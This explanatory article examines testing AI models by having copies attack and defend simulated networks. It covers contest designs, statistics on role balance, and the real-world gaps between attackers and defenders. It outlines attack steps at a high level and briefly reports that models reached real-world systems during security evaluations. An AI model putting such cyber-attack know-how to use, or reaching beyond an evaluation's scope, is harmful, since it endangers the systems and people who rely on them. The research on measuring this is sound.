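# Setting one AI model against itself to test whether it favors cyber attack or defense

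## What it means to set a model against itself

AI models can now do much of the work of breaking into computer systems and much of the work of protecting them. Since 2025, a few groups of security researchers have tested both abilities together by having one copy of a model attack and another copy defend in a simulated cyber contest, then counting how often each succeeds. Some of these researchers take the result as a sign of which side the model's abilities help more. Whether the result supports that conclusion depends on how the contest works and what the researchers count.

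### The two roles and the skills they share

An attacker agent is an AI model with tools and instructions to break into a target system. A defender agent has tools and instructions to protect a system by fixing flaws, watching for intruders or blocking them. Each runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The model chooses a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model then chooses the next command.

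Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, built attacker and defender agents and ran them on the same simulated networks. The attacker starts with an address on the target network and ordinary hacking tools. It scans for machines and open services, exploits a flaw in one of them, searches that machine for passwords and keys, and uses what it finds to reach the next machine. The defender usually starts with a map of the network and the administrator passwords. It tightens the machines' settings, then periodically checks logs and network traffic for signs of an intruder, such as repeated failed logins. If it finds any, it can add a firewall rule, stop a suspicious program, change passwords, isolate a machine or set up a decoy.

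Attack and defense share a lot of work. Suppose a website has a search box and passes whatever a visitor types straight to the operating system. To find this flaw, an attacker and a defender both have to read the code or probe the running site, guess that nothing checks the input, and confirm the guess. The attacker then types a command into the box, while the defender adds the missing check. A model that gets better at finding such flaws therefore gets better at both jobs.

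*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists many overlaps of this kind, which it calls "equivalence classes". Reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code, helps defenders investigate incidents and attackers understand targets. A system that automatically configures machines can also install malware on them. Attackers can even use an attack detector, by practising against it until something gets through.

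The overlap is only partial, though, and a model can be much better at one job than the other. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared two models from their own company, Anthropic. In March 2026 Anthropic had described the older one, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. They attributed the change to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the new model substantially better at patching. General progress can therefore improve both abilities, but from very different starting points and perhaps by very different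 amounts.

### Net cyber advantage

Net cyber advantage describes whether a model's abilities, taken together, help attackers or defenders more. It is related to the offense-defense balance but narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines that balance, an older idea from international relations, as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders".

The older idea of an offense-defense balance has several meanings. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found that writers use it for how likely attacks are, how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, how far one state can coerce another, and even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn doubted that a single definition is feasible or even desirable, and argued that the useful question is how AI shifts the balance from where it stands now.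 A contest between two agents bears on only a small part of this, because it can show how often each agent completes its task but not whether a criminal group would think the attack worth the money or whether a hospital would install the patch.

Testing attack alone shows even less. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), evaluations at that time focused primarily on offensive abilities. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practicing or testing attack and defense. A full takeover of the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with an average of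 16 for Opus 4.6.

That is clear evidence of progress at attacking. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The score also did not measure what Mythos Preview would have done for the people defending that network. If the next model reaches 30 steps but has improved even more at spotting and shutting out intruders, the net cyber advantage has moved toward defenders even though the attack score went up.

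Counting only defensive successes also fails to show whether a model helps attackers or defenders more. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, points out that finding a flaw is valuable to a defender only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. A defender who finds twice as many flaws has gained little if attackers would never have found the extra ones. A test must therefore include both sides to reveal anything about the net effect.

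### Two ways to run the test

Researchers have used two designs, a mirrored contest and a one-sided test.

In an attack-defense contest, each team protects its own machine while trying to break into its opponent's identical one. The contest is mirrored when every agent on both teams runs on the same model. Each team has one attacker agent and one defender agent, so a match involves four copies of the model. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches, each lasting 15 minutes, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 running all four agents. Each defender agent received the administrator password to its own machine, while each attacker agent received only the address of the opponent's. A team earned 100 points for stealing a secret file (a "flag") that an ordinary user account can read and 200 for one that only the administrator can read. It could earn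 up to 200 more for availability, which meant keeping the service on its own machine working for legitimate users. Without the availability points, a defender agent could do very well by switching its machine off.

In a one-sided test, one side only attacks a single network and the other only defends it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used this design. They ran the attacker agent first against an undefended network, then against the same network with one or more defender agents at work, and compared how many flags it captured or how many machines it took over. If the attacker captures nothing from the defended network, only the undefended run can show whether the defender agents stopped it or the network was too hard for it.

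A test is a same-model pairing if the attacker agent and the defender agent run on the same model, and a mixed pairing if they run on different models. The arena is everything else in the test, including the target machines, the rules, the time limit, the starting access and the scoring.

### Why the winner of a mirrored contest is no guide

The winner of a mirrored contest does not show whether the model is better at attack or defense. Both teams have the same model, the same instructions and identical machines, so they have the same chance of winning. If a fraction *d* of matches end in a draw, each team should win half of the rest, or (1 − *d*)/2 of all matches. This holds even if the model is much better at attack than defense, or much worse.

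In a simplified case, only break-ins score, and each attacker agent gets in with probability *p*, independently of the other. A team wins when its attacker agent gets in and the other team's does not, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.1, each team wins 9% of matches and 82% are draws. When *p* is 0.9, most draws occur because both machines fall, and when *p* is 0.1, most occur because both hold. The win and draw rates therefore cannot show whether attack or defense is stronger.

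If two teams designed to be identical had a lopsided record, the cause would be luck or an unintended difference between them.

Who wins is informative when the teams differ. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a team running on alias1, a model from the security company Alias Robotics, played a team running on OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten machines. GPT-5 won on four, alias1 won on two, and the other four were ties. This compares the two models at the whole game, but doesn't show whether either is better at attacking than at defending. Teams can also differ while sharing a model. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a later work with the same short title as the 23-match study, every agent ran on alias1, but only some received strategic guidance from a game-theory program, so a win there is evidence about the guidance.

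In a mirrored contest, the success rate of each role, pooled across teams, can be informative. The 23 matches contained 46 attacker agents and 46 defender agents, so one can calculate the share of attackers that gained initial access, a first working foothold on the target machine, and the share of defenders that fixed a flaw. In the simplified case above, the break-in rate distinguishes the two situations because it is 90% in one and 10% in the other. Rates still need careful interpretation. A low break-in rate might mean that the model defends well or that the machines had few flaws, and "success" for a defender agent can mean several things. But the break-in rate at least measures the right quantity, and a one-sided test yields it directly because the attacking side's result isn't combined with a defensive score.

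### The pairing table

With more than one model available, the possible tests form a grid. A pairing table has attacker models as rows and defender models as columns, and each cell holds a result, such as the share of runs in which the attacker agent reaches its goal. Here is one for two imaginary models, with invented numbers:

| | Defender: Model A | Defender: Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: Model A** | 40% | 70% |
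| **Attacker: Model B** | 15% | 40% |

The same-model pairings lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The other two cells pair different models. Moving along a row changes only the defender's model, and moving down a column changes only the attacker's. Moving along the diagonal changes both.

In this example Model A is better than Model B at both jobs, and the two improvements cancel, so both same-model pairings come out at 40%. Switching from B to A therefore favors neither side in this arena, provided everybody switches together. Someone who ran only those two tests would miss that a defender who still relies on B when the attackers already have A loses 70% of the time. The 70% alone, however, would be a poor measure of whether A's abilities lean toward attack, because A is also the better defender.

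Each table applies to only one arena, and a longer time limit or a different set of machines could change every number in it. Published experiments have filled in only parts of such a table. In the CAIBench match between alias1 and GPT-5, each model attacks the other, so the match covers two mixed pairings. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues filled part of a row, with Opus 4.6 attacking and either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini, defending.

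All of these tests use fixed models. An agent may change its tactics during a match in response to its opponent, but the model's parameters stay the same. Self-play training also has an attacker and a defender compete, but it updates the models so that each learns from the other. *GPT-Red* (2026), for instance, trained an attacking model and a varied collection of defending models at the same time. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model alternates between the two roles. Both projects concern attacks on AI models themselves, such as prompts that draw out harmful answers, rather than network break-ins. They aim to improve a model, whereas a same-model pairing is supposed to measure an existing one. According to *ACEA* (2026), which covers the same field, the self-play methods it reviews lack the common arena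 that a pairing table requires, where any attacker can meet any defender.

Supporters of the same-model test argue that when one model plays both sides, the opponents have equal general ability, so the result reflects how much the model's skills favor attack or defense. Critics reply that real attackers and defenders have different models, access and incentives, so a contest between copies omits much of what determines which side gains.

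## The case for using the same model on both sides

Suppose an attacker agent running on one model breaks into nine out of ten networks defended by an agent running on another model. Attack may be easier than defense, or the attacker's model may be better, in which case swapping the models would reverse the result. We can't distinguish between these explanations from that test alone.

Models differ enough to make this a serious problem. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues sent Opus 4.6 and the smaller alias2-mini to attack eight undefended networks containing 164 flags in total. Opus 4.6 captured 67 and alias2-mini captured none. Against an Opus 4.6 defender, alias2-mini would presumably have captured none again, and anyone who saw only that match could have credited the defender with a perfect record. The undefended run would reveal the mistake in a case this extreme. But if an attacker's capture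 rate fell from 40% to 10% once a defender agent started work, the undefended run wouldn't show whether defense was the easier job or the defender was the better model.

When both agents run on the same model, neither side can win by having the better model. How often attacks succeed then depends on how well the model does each job and how hard this arena makes each job. The model may still be much better at one job than the other, and the test is meant to detect that kind of imbalance. Opus 4.6, for example, could find flaws in Firefox but hardly ever exploit them.

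### Comparing the roles under the same conditions

The researchers who ran the 23 matches wanted to test a claim that others had made without an experiment. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* argues that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, although coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* summarizes the reasons for such claims. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to stop every attack. Fixes are expensive and slow to install, and hospitals take 471 days on average. An attacker can also rerun an unreliable AI tool until it works, whereas a defender has to keep the service running and can tolerate few mistakes.

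Most of these reasons concern the circumstances in which people attack and defend, and offer little evidence about which job a model does better. The 23 matches removed most of those circumstances. Both roles had the same model, machines and time limit, and the defender could patch without a hospital committee's approval. The researchers describe this as "isolating relative role difficulty without heterogeneous deployment timelines".

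They didn't deny that slow patching exists or claim that their findings apply to every setting. They proposed adding such obstacles to the test step by step, for example by requiring several stages of approval for each patch or by letting patches conflict with other software on the machine. This is a good reason to start with an artificial test, because a same-model match without obstacles would be the baseline, and each later run would show how much one obstacle hurts the defender.

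Only the defender agents started with a password, so the conditions were not quite identical. This difference is realistic, but it is part of the "role difficulty" that the matches measured. The researchers also ask whether AI systems are "inherently more effective at attacking or defending", which can't be determined from a single arena. If they had given the attacker agents an ordinary user's password, the same model would probably have looked better at attack.

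### What happens when both sides improve

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also argue that a test stays useful for longer when the same model plays both sides. On flag-hunting puzzles with no defender, success rates rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months, and Opus 4.6 solved 93% of one widely used set, Cybench, at the first attempt. Once models solve nearly everything, a test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. If the defender runs on the attacker's model, each new model strengthens both sides, so nobody has to redesign the network by hand to keep the test difficult.

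They go further and predict that defensive gains will match offensive ones, but the only same-model pairing they ran was Opus 4.6 against itself, so they had no second model generation to compare it with. The argument doesn't need an exact match, because the test stays hard as long as defense roughly keeps up. If the gains were equal, the success rate would not change. A test can also become useless if the attacker does too badly. In some of their runs the attacker captured nothing, so even a better defender could not have improved the result.

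Before these agents existed, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked more generally what happens when both sides grow stronger together. Their paper, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, covers war as well as computers. If two neighboring countries both double their armies, does invasion become easier or harder? If spending on cyberattacks and on cybersecurity both double, do more attacks succeed?

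To answer, they used a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives an attacker's expected success after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. They then fixed the ratio between *A* and *D* and let both grow. With a ratio of one, the two sides always invest equally, so any change in the attacker's success comes from the growth in investment.

Their cyber model concerns flaws that the software's makers and users don't yet know about. A system has *N* such flaws. Each side finds them at random, one for every unit of effort, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

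*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose a system has ten flaws and two sides search for them with equal effort. If each finds one flaw, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average, because the defender will rarely have found the same one. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps along a border that a large one fills.

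Equal growth in attack and defense doesn't always end up favoring the defender. In a simple model of missile defense, each interceptor has a fixed 20% chance of missing, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten interceptors against ten missiles let two through on average, and a hundred against a hundred let through twenty. Equal growth keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can somehow fill the sky with interceptors.

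Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as extra investment by both sides, which gives a same-model test its theoretical basis. If attackers and defenders both adopt each new model, every release raises *A* and *D* together, and a series of same-model pairings shows how the balance changes. Their theory also implies that one step in the series may not show the longer trend, since a shift toward attack with one model could reverse with the next. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous. They expected defense to win in the long run only if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

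Part of the ambiguity comes from overlap between the flaws each side finds. The simple model assumes that the two sides' findings are independent. When the authors relaxed this assumption, more overlap favored the defender, who fixes any flaw that both sides find. If both sides find the same five flaws out of ten, the attacker has none left, instead of the 2.5 expected under independence. The authors suggested that highly optimized tools might overlap more than human searchers do. Two copies of one model probably overlap a great deal, so testing a model against itself may make defense look somewhat stronger than testing two different but equally skilled models would.

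### What a single result contains

A small formula helps to show what a same-model test isolates. If attacks succeed with probability *p*, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Now suppose that

log-odds of attack success = *a* − *d* + *r*

where *a* is the attacking model's skill at attack, *d* is the defending model's skill at defense, and *r* is the effect of the arena. A network full of holes has a high *r*. So does one where the attacker starts with a stolen password. In a mixed pairing, *a* and *d* belong to different models, which is why a lopsided result may show only that one model is better. In a same-model pairing they belong to the same model.

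Chess is the easy case because White and Black need the same skill. When the same player takes both sides, *a* and *d* are equal and cancel out, leaving only *r*, which here is the advantage of moving first. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) used this method to measure how much different rules favor White, who moves first. The player was AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself, trained afresh for each set of rules. A score of 50%, counting a draw as half a win, means that the rules favor neither side. In 10,000 games of ordinary chess at one second per move, White scored 51.8%. When pawns could advance two squares from anywhere on the board, White scored 56.8%.

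In a cyber contest, *a* and *d* measure different skills, so they need not cancel. The result for one model reflects the sum *a* − *d* + *r*, and repeating the contest cannot separate *r* from the rest. A 50% success rate could come from a model that is much better at attack facing a well-protected network, or from one that is much better at defense guarding a poorly protected one, so 50% is not a natural point of balance. The arena's designers can also raise or lower the rate without changing the model. For example, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the defender a 30-minute head start on their two most realistic networks, which lowered *r*.

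The 23-match study has a similar problem. Its null hypothesis, the default assumption its statistics were meant to test, was that attacker agents gain initial access as often as defender agents patch a flaw. But equal rates are no more natural a balance point than 50%, because the rates depend on how hard the flaws are to exploit and what counts as a successful defense. The defenders' lead in *Cybersecurity AI* disappeared once they were also required to keep the service running.

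### What two models can reveal

Testing a second model in the same arena avoids the problem of the unknown *r*. In an invented example, model X succeeds in 30% of its attacks on a network defended by another copy of X, and its successor, model Y, succeeds in 45% of its attacks against a copy of itself.

| Same-model pairing | Attack success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against X | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
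| Y against Y | 45% | 0.82 | −0.20 |

Subtracting the first log-odds from the second gives a shift of 0.65 toward attack in that arena. Since *r* is in both sums, it drops out:

(*a*<sub>Y</sub> − *a*<sub>X</sub>) − (*d*<sub>Y</sub> − *d*<sub>X</sub>) = 0.65

Attack skill has therefore grown by 0.65 more than defense skill, and the odds of a successful attack have almost doubled. This is true even though Y still fails more often than it succeeds.

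We still don't know how much each skill changed. Attack skill might have risen by 0.65 while defense skill stayed the same, or attack might have risen by 2.65 and defense by 2. Y might even be no better than X at attack and worse at defense. All three possibilities produce the same pair of results.

Log-odds are more useful here than percentages because the same change in skill moves a percentage by different amounts in different arenas. In an easier network, with *r* higher by 1.5, X would succeed against itself 66% of the time and Y 79%. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 13, but the shift in log-odds would still be 0.65.

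All this depends on skills adding and on *r* being the same for both models. If skills add, a given improvement in defense lowers the log-odds by the same amount whichever model attacks. That can easily fail, for example when a defender closes the only way into a network and extra attack skill no longer helps. Researchers could test whether skills add by also running the two mixed pairings, whose log-odds should then have the same sum as those of the same-model pairings, here −1.05.

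Keeping *r* the same takes more than reusing the same machines. The harness used in the 23 matches had trouble opening a remote command line on a machine the attacker had broken into, and people had to steer the agents toward other methods. Later versions fixed this. If somebody tested X with the old harness and Y with the new one, the fix would look like a shift toward attack. A short time limit could also hurt a slow model's attacks more than its defenses, and instructions tuned for one model may suit another badly.

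Even when the rules stay the same, *r* can change as the players improve. When Tomašev and colleagues gave AlphaZero a minute per move instead of a second, White's score in ordinary chess fell from 51.8% to 50.8%. The two sides were still equally skilled, so a gap between *a* and *d* can't have caused the drop. Moving first had become less of an advantage. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's flaw-finding model, equal growth on both sides also changes the outcome. Some of the 0.65 could therefore come from stronger opponents changing the balance on the same network.

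A company choosing between X and Y may not care about that distinction. If it wants to know whether attacks on this network become easier when both sides upgrade, the rise from 30% to 45% shows that they do, without either assumption. The assumptions matter only to someone who wants to say that the model's skills have shifted toward attack, or to predict what will happen on another network.

Either way, the rise has to be distinguished from chance, which takes many runs. With 46 independent attempts per model, the number in the 23 matches, the 95% confidence interval for the shift would be about −0.2 to 1.5, so the true shift could be zero or even slightly toward defense. With 100 attempts per model, the interval would be about 0.07 to 1.2, which barely excludes zero.

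## The objection that real attackers and defenders are not alike

Suppose that, over enough runs to rule out chance, attacks on the network succeed 30% of the time when both sides use model X and 45% when both use model Y. A critic can accept both numbers and still doubt that a hospital can learn much about its own risk from them. Criminals may already have Y while the hospital's defenders still rely on X. The criminals know little about the hospital's network at first, but they could have picked any other hospital instead. If their attack fails, they can try again tomorrow, whereas a mistake by the defenders could take down the computers on every ward.

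### When only one side has the new model

A hospital that upgrades late needs to know how often Y's attacks succeed against a network that X defends. The two same-model results don't determine that rate, because they show only that attack skill grew by 0.65 log-odds more than defense skill.

If attack skill grew by 0.65 from X to Y and defense skill did not grow, X defends as well as Y does, and Y's attacks succeed 45% of the time against either model. If attack skill instead grew by 2.0 and defense skill by 1.35, Y's attacks succeed 76% of the time against X. When X attacks itself, the log-odds of success are −0.85, and replacing only the attacker with Y raises them to −0.85 + 2.0 = 1.15.

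| Change from X to Y | X attacks X | Y attacks Y | Y attacks X | X attacks Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack +0.65, defense unchanged | 30% | 45% | 45% | 30% |
| Attack +2.0, defense +1.35 | 30% | 45% | 76% | 10% |

The same-model pairings alone would give identical results in both rows. The log-odds of Y successfully attacking X exceed those of Y successfully attacking itself by exactly the gain in defense skill from X to Y, which a defender who upgrades late doesn't yet have. So for any given pair of same-model results, a late upgrader is worse off when the new model improves defense more.

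The two rows also call for different decisions. In the first, buying Y does not improve the hospital's defense, and a company that gave defenders Y before attackers had it would leave the break-in rate at 30%. In the second, buying Y cuts the rate from 76% to 45%, and giving defenders Y first would cut it from 30% to 10%.

Companies do have to decide who gets access to a model first. Anthropic gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Mosk found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they publicly disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. Anthropic could not have learned from a same-model test of Mythos Preview, however precise, whether such a head start would help much.

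The formula also ignores the possibility that two different models may find different flaws. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* suggests this may happen even when attackers and defenders search the same system with AI, because the models' output is partly random. Defenders would then fix one set of flaws while attackers exploited another. In the earlier example, where each side finds five flaws out of ten, the attacker could still exploit all five it found.

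The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and randomness would also affect two copies of one model. But if two copies find more of the same flaws than two different models do, Y's attacks on X could succeed more than 76% of the time, because X would miss some of the flaws that Y finds.

### Knowing the network and choosing the target

Only the defender agents in the 23 matches started with a password, and the logs that *Cybersecurity AI* reproduces from one match show the effect. One team's defender agent opened its website's source code and saw that the site pasted a visitor's email address straight into a page template, so a visitor could slip in instructions. The same team's attacker agent found the same flaw in an identical website, but from outside it had to send a series of trial inputs and study the replies to work out which template software the site used.

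Real defenders have this advantage and can also rearrange the network to slow an intruder down. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense Defense Balance* (2025) that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if they use their ability to impose delays and obstacles. That depends on AI doing defensive work reliably and on defenders keeping up with new flaws and tactics.

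In the 23 matches, defender agents had only part of this home advantage. The rules stopped them from changing passwords or completely blocking incoming connections, which a real administrator might do after spotting an intruder. The attacker agents had restrictions too. They couldn't guess passwords by brute force or flood the machine with traffic, and their instructions told them to use the quickest methods because they had only 15 minutes.

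Real attackers also do not always begin with just an address. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. An arena that withholds every password from the attacker leaves out one of the easiest ways in.

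The attacker's freedom to choose a target is harder to reproduce. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into each of nine hospitals and a 70% chance of breaking into a tenth. Researchers who tested all ten would presumably report something like the average success rate, 8.8%. But an attacker who can tell which hospital is the weak one succeeds 70% of the time, and one who can't tell but attacks all ten has a 75% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent.

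*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* makes a similar point about attackers who go after thousands or millions of systems at once, as the operators of Mirai did to build their botnet of hijacked devices. The 2% figure still applies to each of the nine well-defended hospitals, though. Attackers' freedom to choose their targets therefore matters a great deal to a government worried about hospitals in general, but much less to the security chief of a well-defended one.

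Attackers also choose when to strike, and a good moment is just after a software maker publishes a patch. The same paper describes how attackers can watch for new patches, use the public information to build an exploit, and attack organizations that haven't installed the patch. This reverses part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning, because in their model the attacker can no longer use a flaw once the defender finds it. Here, attackers can learn about a flaw because the software maker found it, and they can exploit that flaw until the customer installs the patch.

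### One success is enough for the attacker

In September 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. Chismon argues that defenders cannot use AI agents as freely as attackers can, starting from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

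An attacker asks whether it has an exploit for a particular flaw, or how to avoid detection, and a capable model can work on both questions. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats the post's examples of what delays defenders. Somebody has to find the money to replace an old server, agree on a time for installing patches, or approve a firewall change when nobody is certain what it might break. An agent that writes a perfect patch in two minutes doesn't speed up any of these decisions.

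Chismon also argues that attackers can tell whether they have succeeded more easily than defenders can. As Martin reports, an exploit works or it doesn't, and malware "calls home" once it is running. Such clear signals suit automated tools, which can keep trying until they get one. Defenders often have no such signal. A quiet week might mean that the new firewall rule is working, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder got in unnoticed.

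Defenders also experiment on the systems they are trying to protect. A bad patch can cut off remote access for a whole company, so Chismon thinks a human has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. He says some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a defensive mistake that does the same, except that they can't complain to the attacker.

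The 23-match study responded to an earlier version of this argument. *Cybersecurity AI* cites two analyses of "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what attackers could already do. But the second is a web summary of the first, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, so both contain the same argument.

That paper's main argument is that errors hurt defenders more than attackers. A detector that raises a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work, and one that misses an attack can leave the whole system exposed. Automatic patches need checking before they go live, which will probably require people, according to the paper. An attacker whose tool fails can adjust it and run it again, or try it on another system, so attackers can use a technology long before it is reliable enough for defenders.

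An AI agent's mistakes can matter much more to a defender than to an attacker. Suppose each attempt by an attacker agent succeeds 5% of the time, and each change by a defender agent breaks the service 5% of the time. Over twenty independent attempts, the attacker has a 64% chance of getting in at least once, even though each attempt will probably fail. Over twenty independent changes, the defender has the same 64% chance of causing at least one outage, even though each change is 95% likely to be safe.

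Real attempts aren't independent, because an attack that failed once may keep failing for the same reason, and repeated failures can set off alarms. The argument also weakens as models improve. If a defender agent broke the service only once in 200 changes, the chance of an outage over twenty changes would be less than 10%. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* dates from April 2025, when the best models rarely solved expert-level hacking exercises, and its case against trusting AI with defense rests partly on how unreliable models were then.

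The paper's argument about costs depends less on reliability. Attackers strike when they expect to make more than they spend, and defenders buy protection when it seems worth the price. If AI makes attacks cheaper and defense more expensive, defenders with little money may drop some protections, which makes attacking them even more profitable. In the talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, Song (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, says that models can now find previously unknown flaws for "a few dollars". Defenders can also find flaws at that price, but they can't quickly install fixes on every machine in a hospital for a few dollars.

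The paper gives several reasons why attackers may not keep their short-term advantage. Large organizations usually have more computing power and expertise than individual attackers. Defenders could get early access to new models, use AI to write and check patches, and eventually build systems with mathematical proofs of security, though all of this takes time.

Many experts also expect AI to favor attackers in the near term. That is the forecast in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US scientific advisory body. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, 57% of respondents said AI was helping attackers more in the near term, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Yet more than eight in ten said it would very likely improve the defensive tasks they were asked about, from finding flaws to responding to incidents. Many respondents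 must therefore hold both views, perhaps because they think approvals, budgets and old equipment limit defense more than a lack of ability does. The survey figures alone can't show whether that is their reason.

Evidence from actual attacks is less clear. When Martin wrote in September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC was describing incidents in which AI agents tried to break into organizations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. In its account, quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the agents used common tools against familiar weaknesses, and the change was that attackers could work faster and more persistently at low cost. This supports the point about cheap repeated attempts more than any claim that models are especially skilled at attack.

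### How far the test's supporters can answer

Supporters of the same-model test can reply that it is meant to measure whether a model's abilities favor attack or defense, not who is winning in the world. Late upgrades and slow committees aren't abilities of the model. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise concluded that the net advantage from AI cyber tools is not predetermined, varies from tool to tool, and can be measured. If critics think an obstacle matters, researchers can add it to the arena and measure how much the result changes, as *Cybersecurity AI* proposes.

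This is a fair answer to the point about unequal models as long as nobody uses the result to predict what happens when one side upgrades first. Adding obstacles to the arena won't help with that prediction, because both sides would still use the same model. Researchers need to run Y against X, which is much easier than simulating a hospital's bureaucracy because the machines, rules and scoring can stay the same. If skills add as the formula assumes, a single mixed pairing is enough to distinguish the 45% case from the 76% case.

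Researchers can handle differences in access mostly as they handle other obstacles, by changing the settings of the arena. They can give the attacker agent a stolen password, hide part of the network map from the defender agent, or let the attack begin a day after a patch becomes public. They could also give one attacker agent ten networks, each with its own defender agent, and let it decide where to spend its time. But each choice produces a different success rate, and none is neutral. For example, starting the attacker with only an address is no more natural than starting it with a stolen password.

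The reply is weakest on incentives, although some are easy to include in a test. The 23 matches already penalized downtime, though a hospital might consider an outage much worse, relative to a stolen file, than the scoring did. A test could also give attackers unlimited attempts. To model approvals, researchers could use the advice in the NCSC post. According to Martin, it tells defenders to judge the risk of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The arena might let a defender agent make easily reversible changes immediately and delay the others by an hour.

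Such a delay does more than make defense harder by a fixed amount, however. It can reduce the value of being good at defense. If no patch goes live before the match ends, an agent that writes excellent patches gains nothing from that skill. The earlier formula can represent this by letting only a share *s* of defense skill take effect:

log-odds of attack success = *a* − *s* × *d* + *r*

Suppose a new model improves attack skill by 1.0 and defense skill by 1.35. With no delays, *s* is 1, and the log-odds of a successful attack fall by 0.35 when both sides upgrade. If delays cut *s* to 0.5, the log-odds rise by 1.0 − 0.675 = 0.325. If attacks succeeded 30% of the time with the old model in both cases, the upgrade would lower the rate to 23% without delays and raise it to 37% with them.

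These numbers are invented, but they show how the same improvement in the same two abilities can favor defense in one arena and attack in the other. Net cyber advantage therefore depends on the arena as well as the model, so the test does not measure what the model's abilities favor on their own. A result from an arena without delays can have the wrong sign for a hospital. Adding delays to the test would reveal this, which is a good reason to use the method *Cybersecurity AI* proposes and to avoid drawing general conclusions until someone has used it.

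Adding obstacles one at a time can also miss how they combine. A day's delay in fixing a flaw may matter little if the attacker gets only one attempt, and unlimited attempts may matter little if defenders fix the flaw within a minute of the first alarm. An attacker with unlimited attempts and a whole day to make them could do far better than the two separate tests would suggest, so researchers would have to test at least some obstacles together.

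Researchers running the test would also need to know how large the obstacles are in practice, which they can't learn from a contest between agents. The finding that hospitals take an average of 471 days to install fixes, for example, came from studying hospitals. That delay may also change. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* predicts that AI will speed up installation by writing tests, correcting configuration errors and finding conflicts between software packages. A contest with a fixed delay would not capture that benefit of a better model.

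Mosk's study offers a little evidence that organizations can keep up. The firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed far more flaws and still fixed reported ones as quickly as before. But these are large technology companies repairing their own products, whereas a hospital has to install other companies' fixes on equipment that it can't easily switch off.

When a test instructs an agent to attack, it leaves out a criminal group's decision about whether an attack is worth the money. If an attack costs $10,000, succeeds 10% of the time and pays $50,000 when it does, the group expects to lose $5,000 per attempt. If a new model lowers the cost to $1,000, the group expects to gain $4,000 per attempt and has an incentive to attack as many hospitals as it can. The test would show a 10% success rate in both cases and miss this change in incentive.

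## Whether attackers and defenders have the same models in practice

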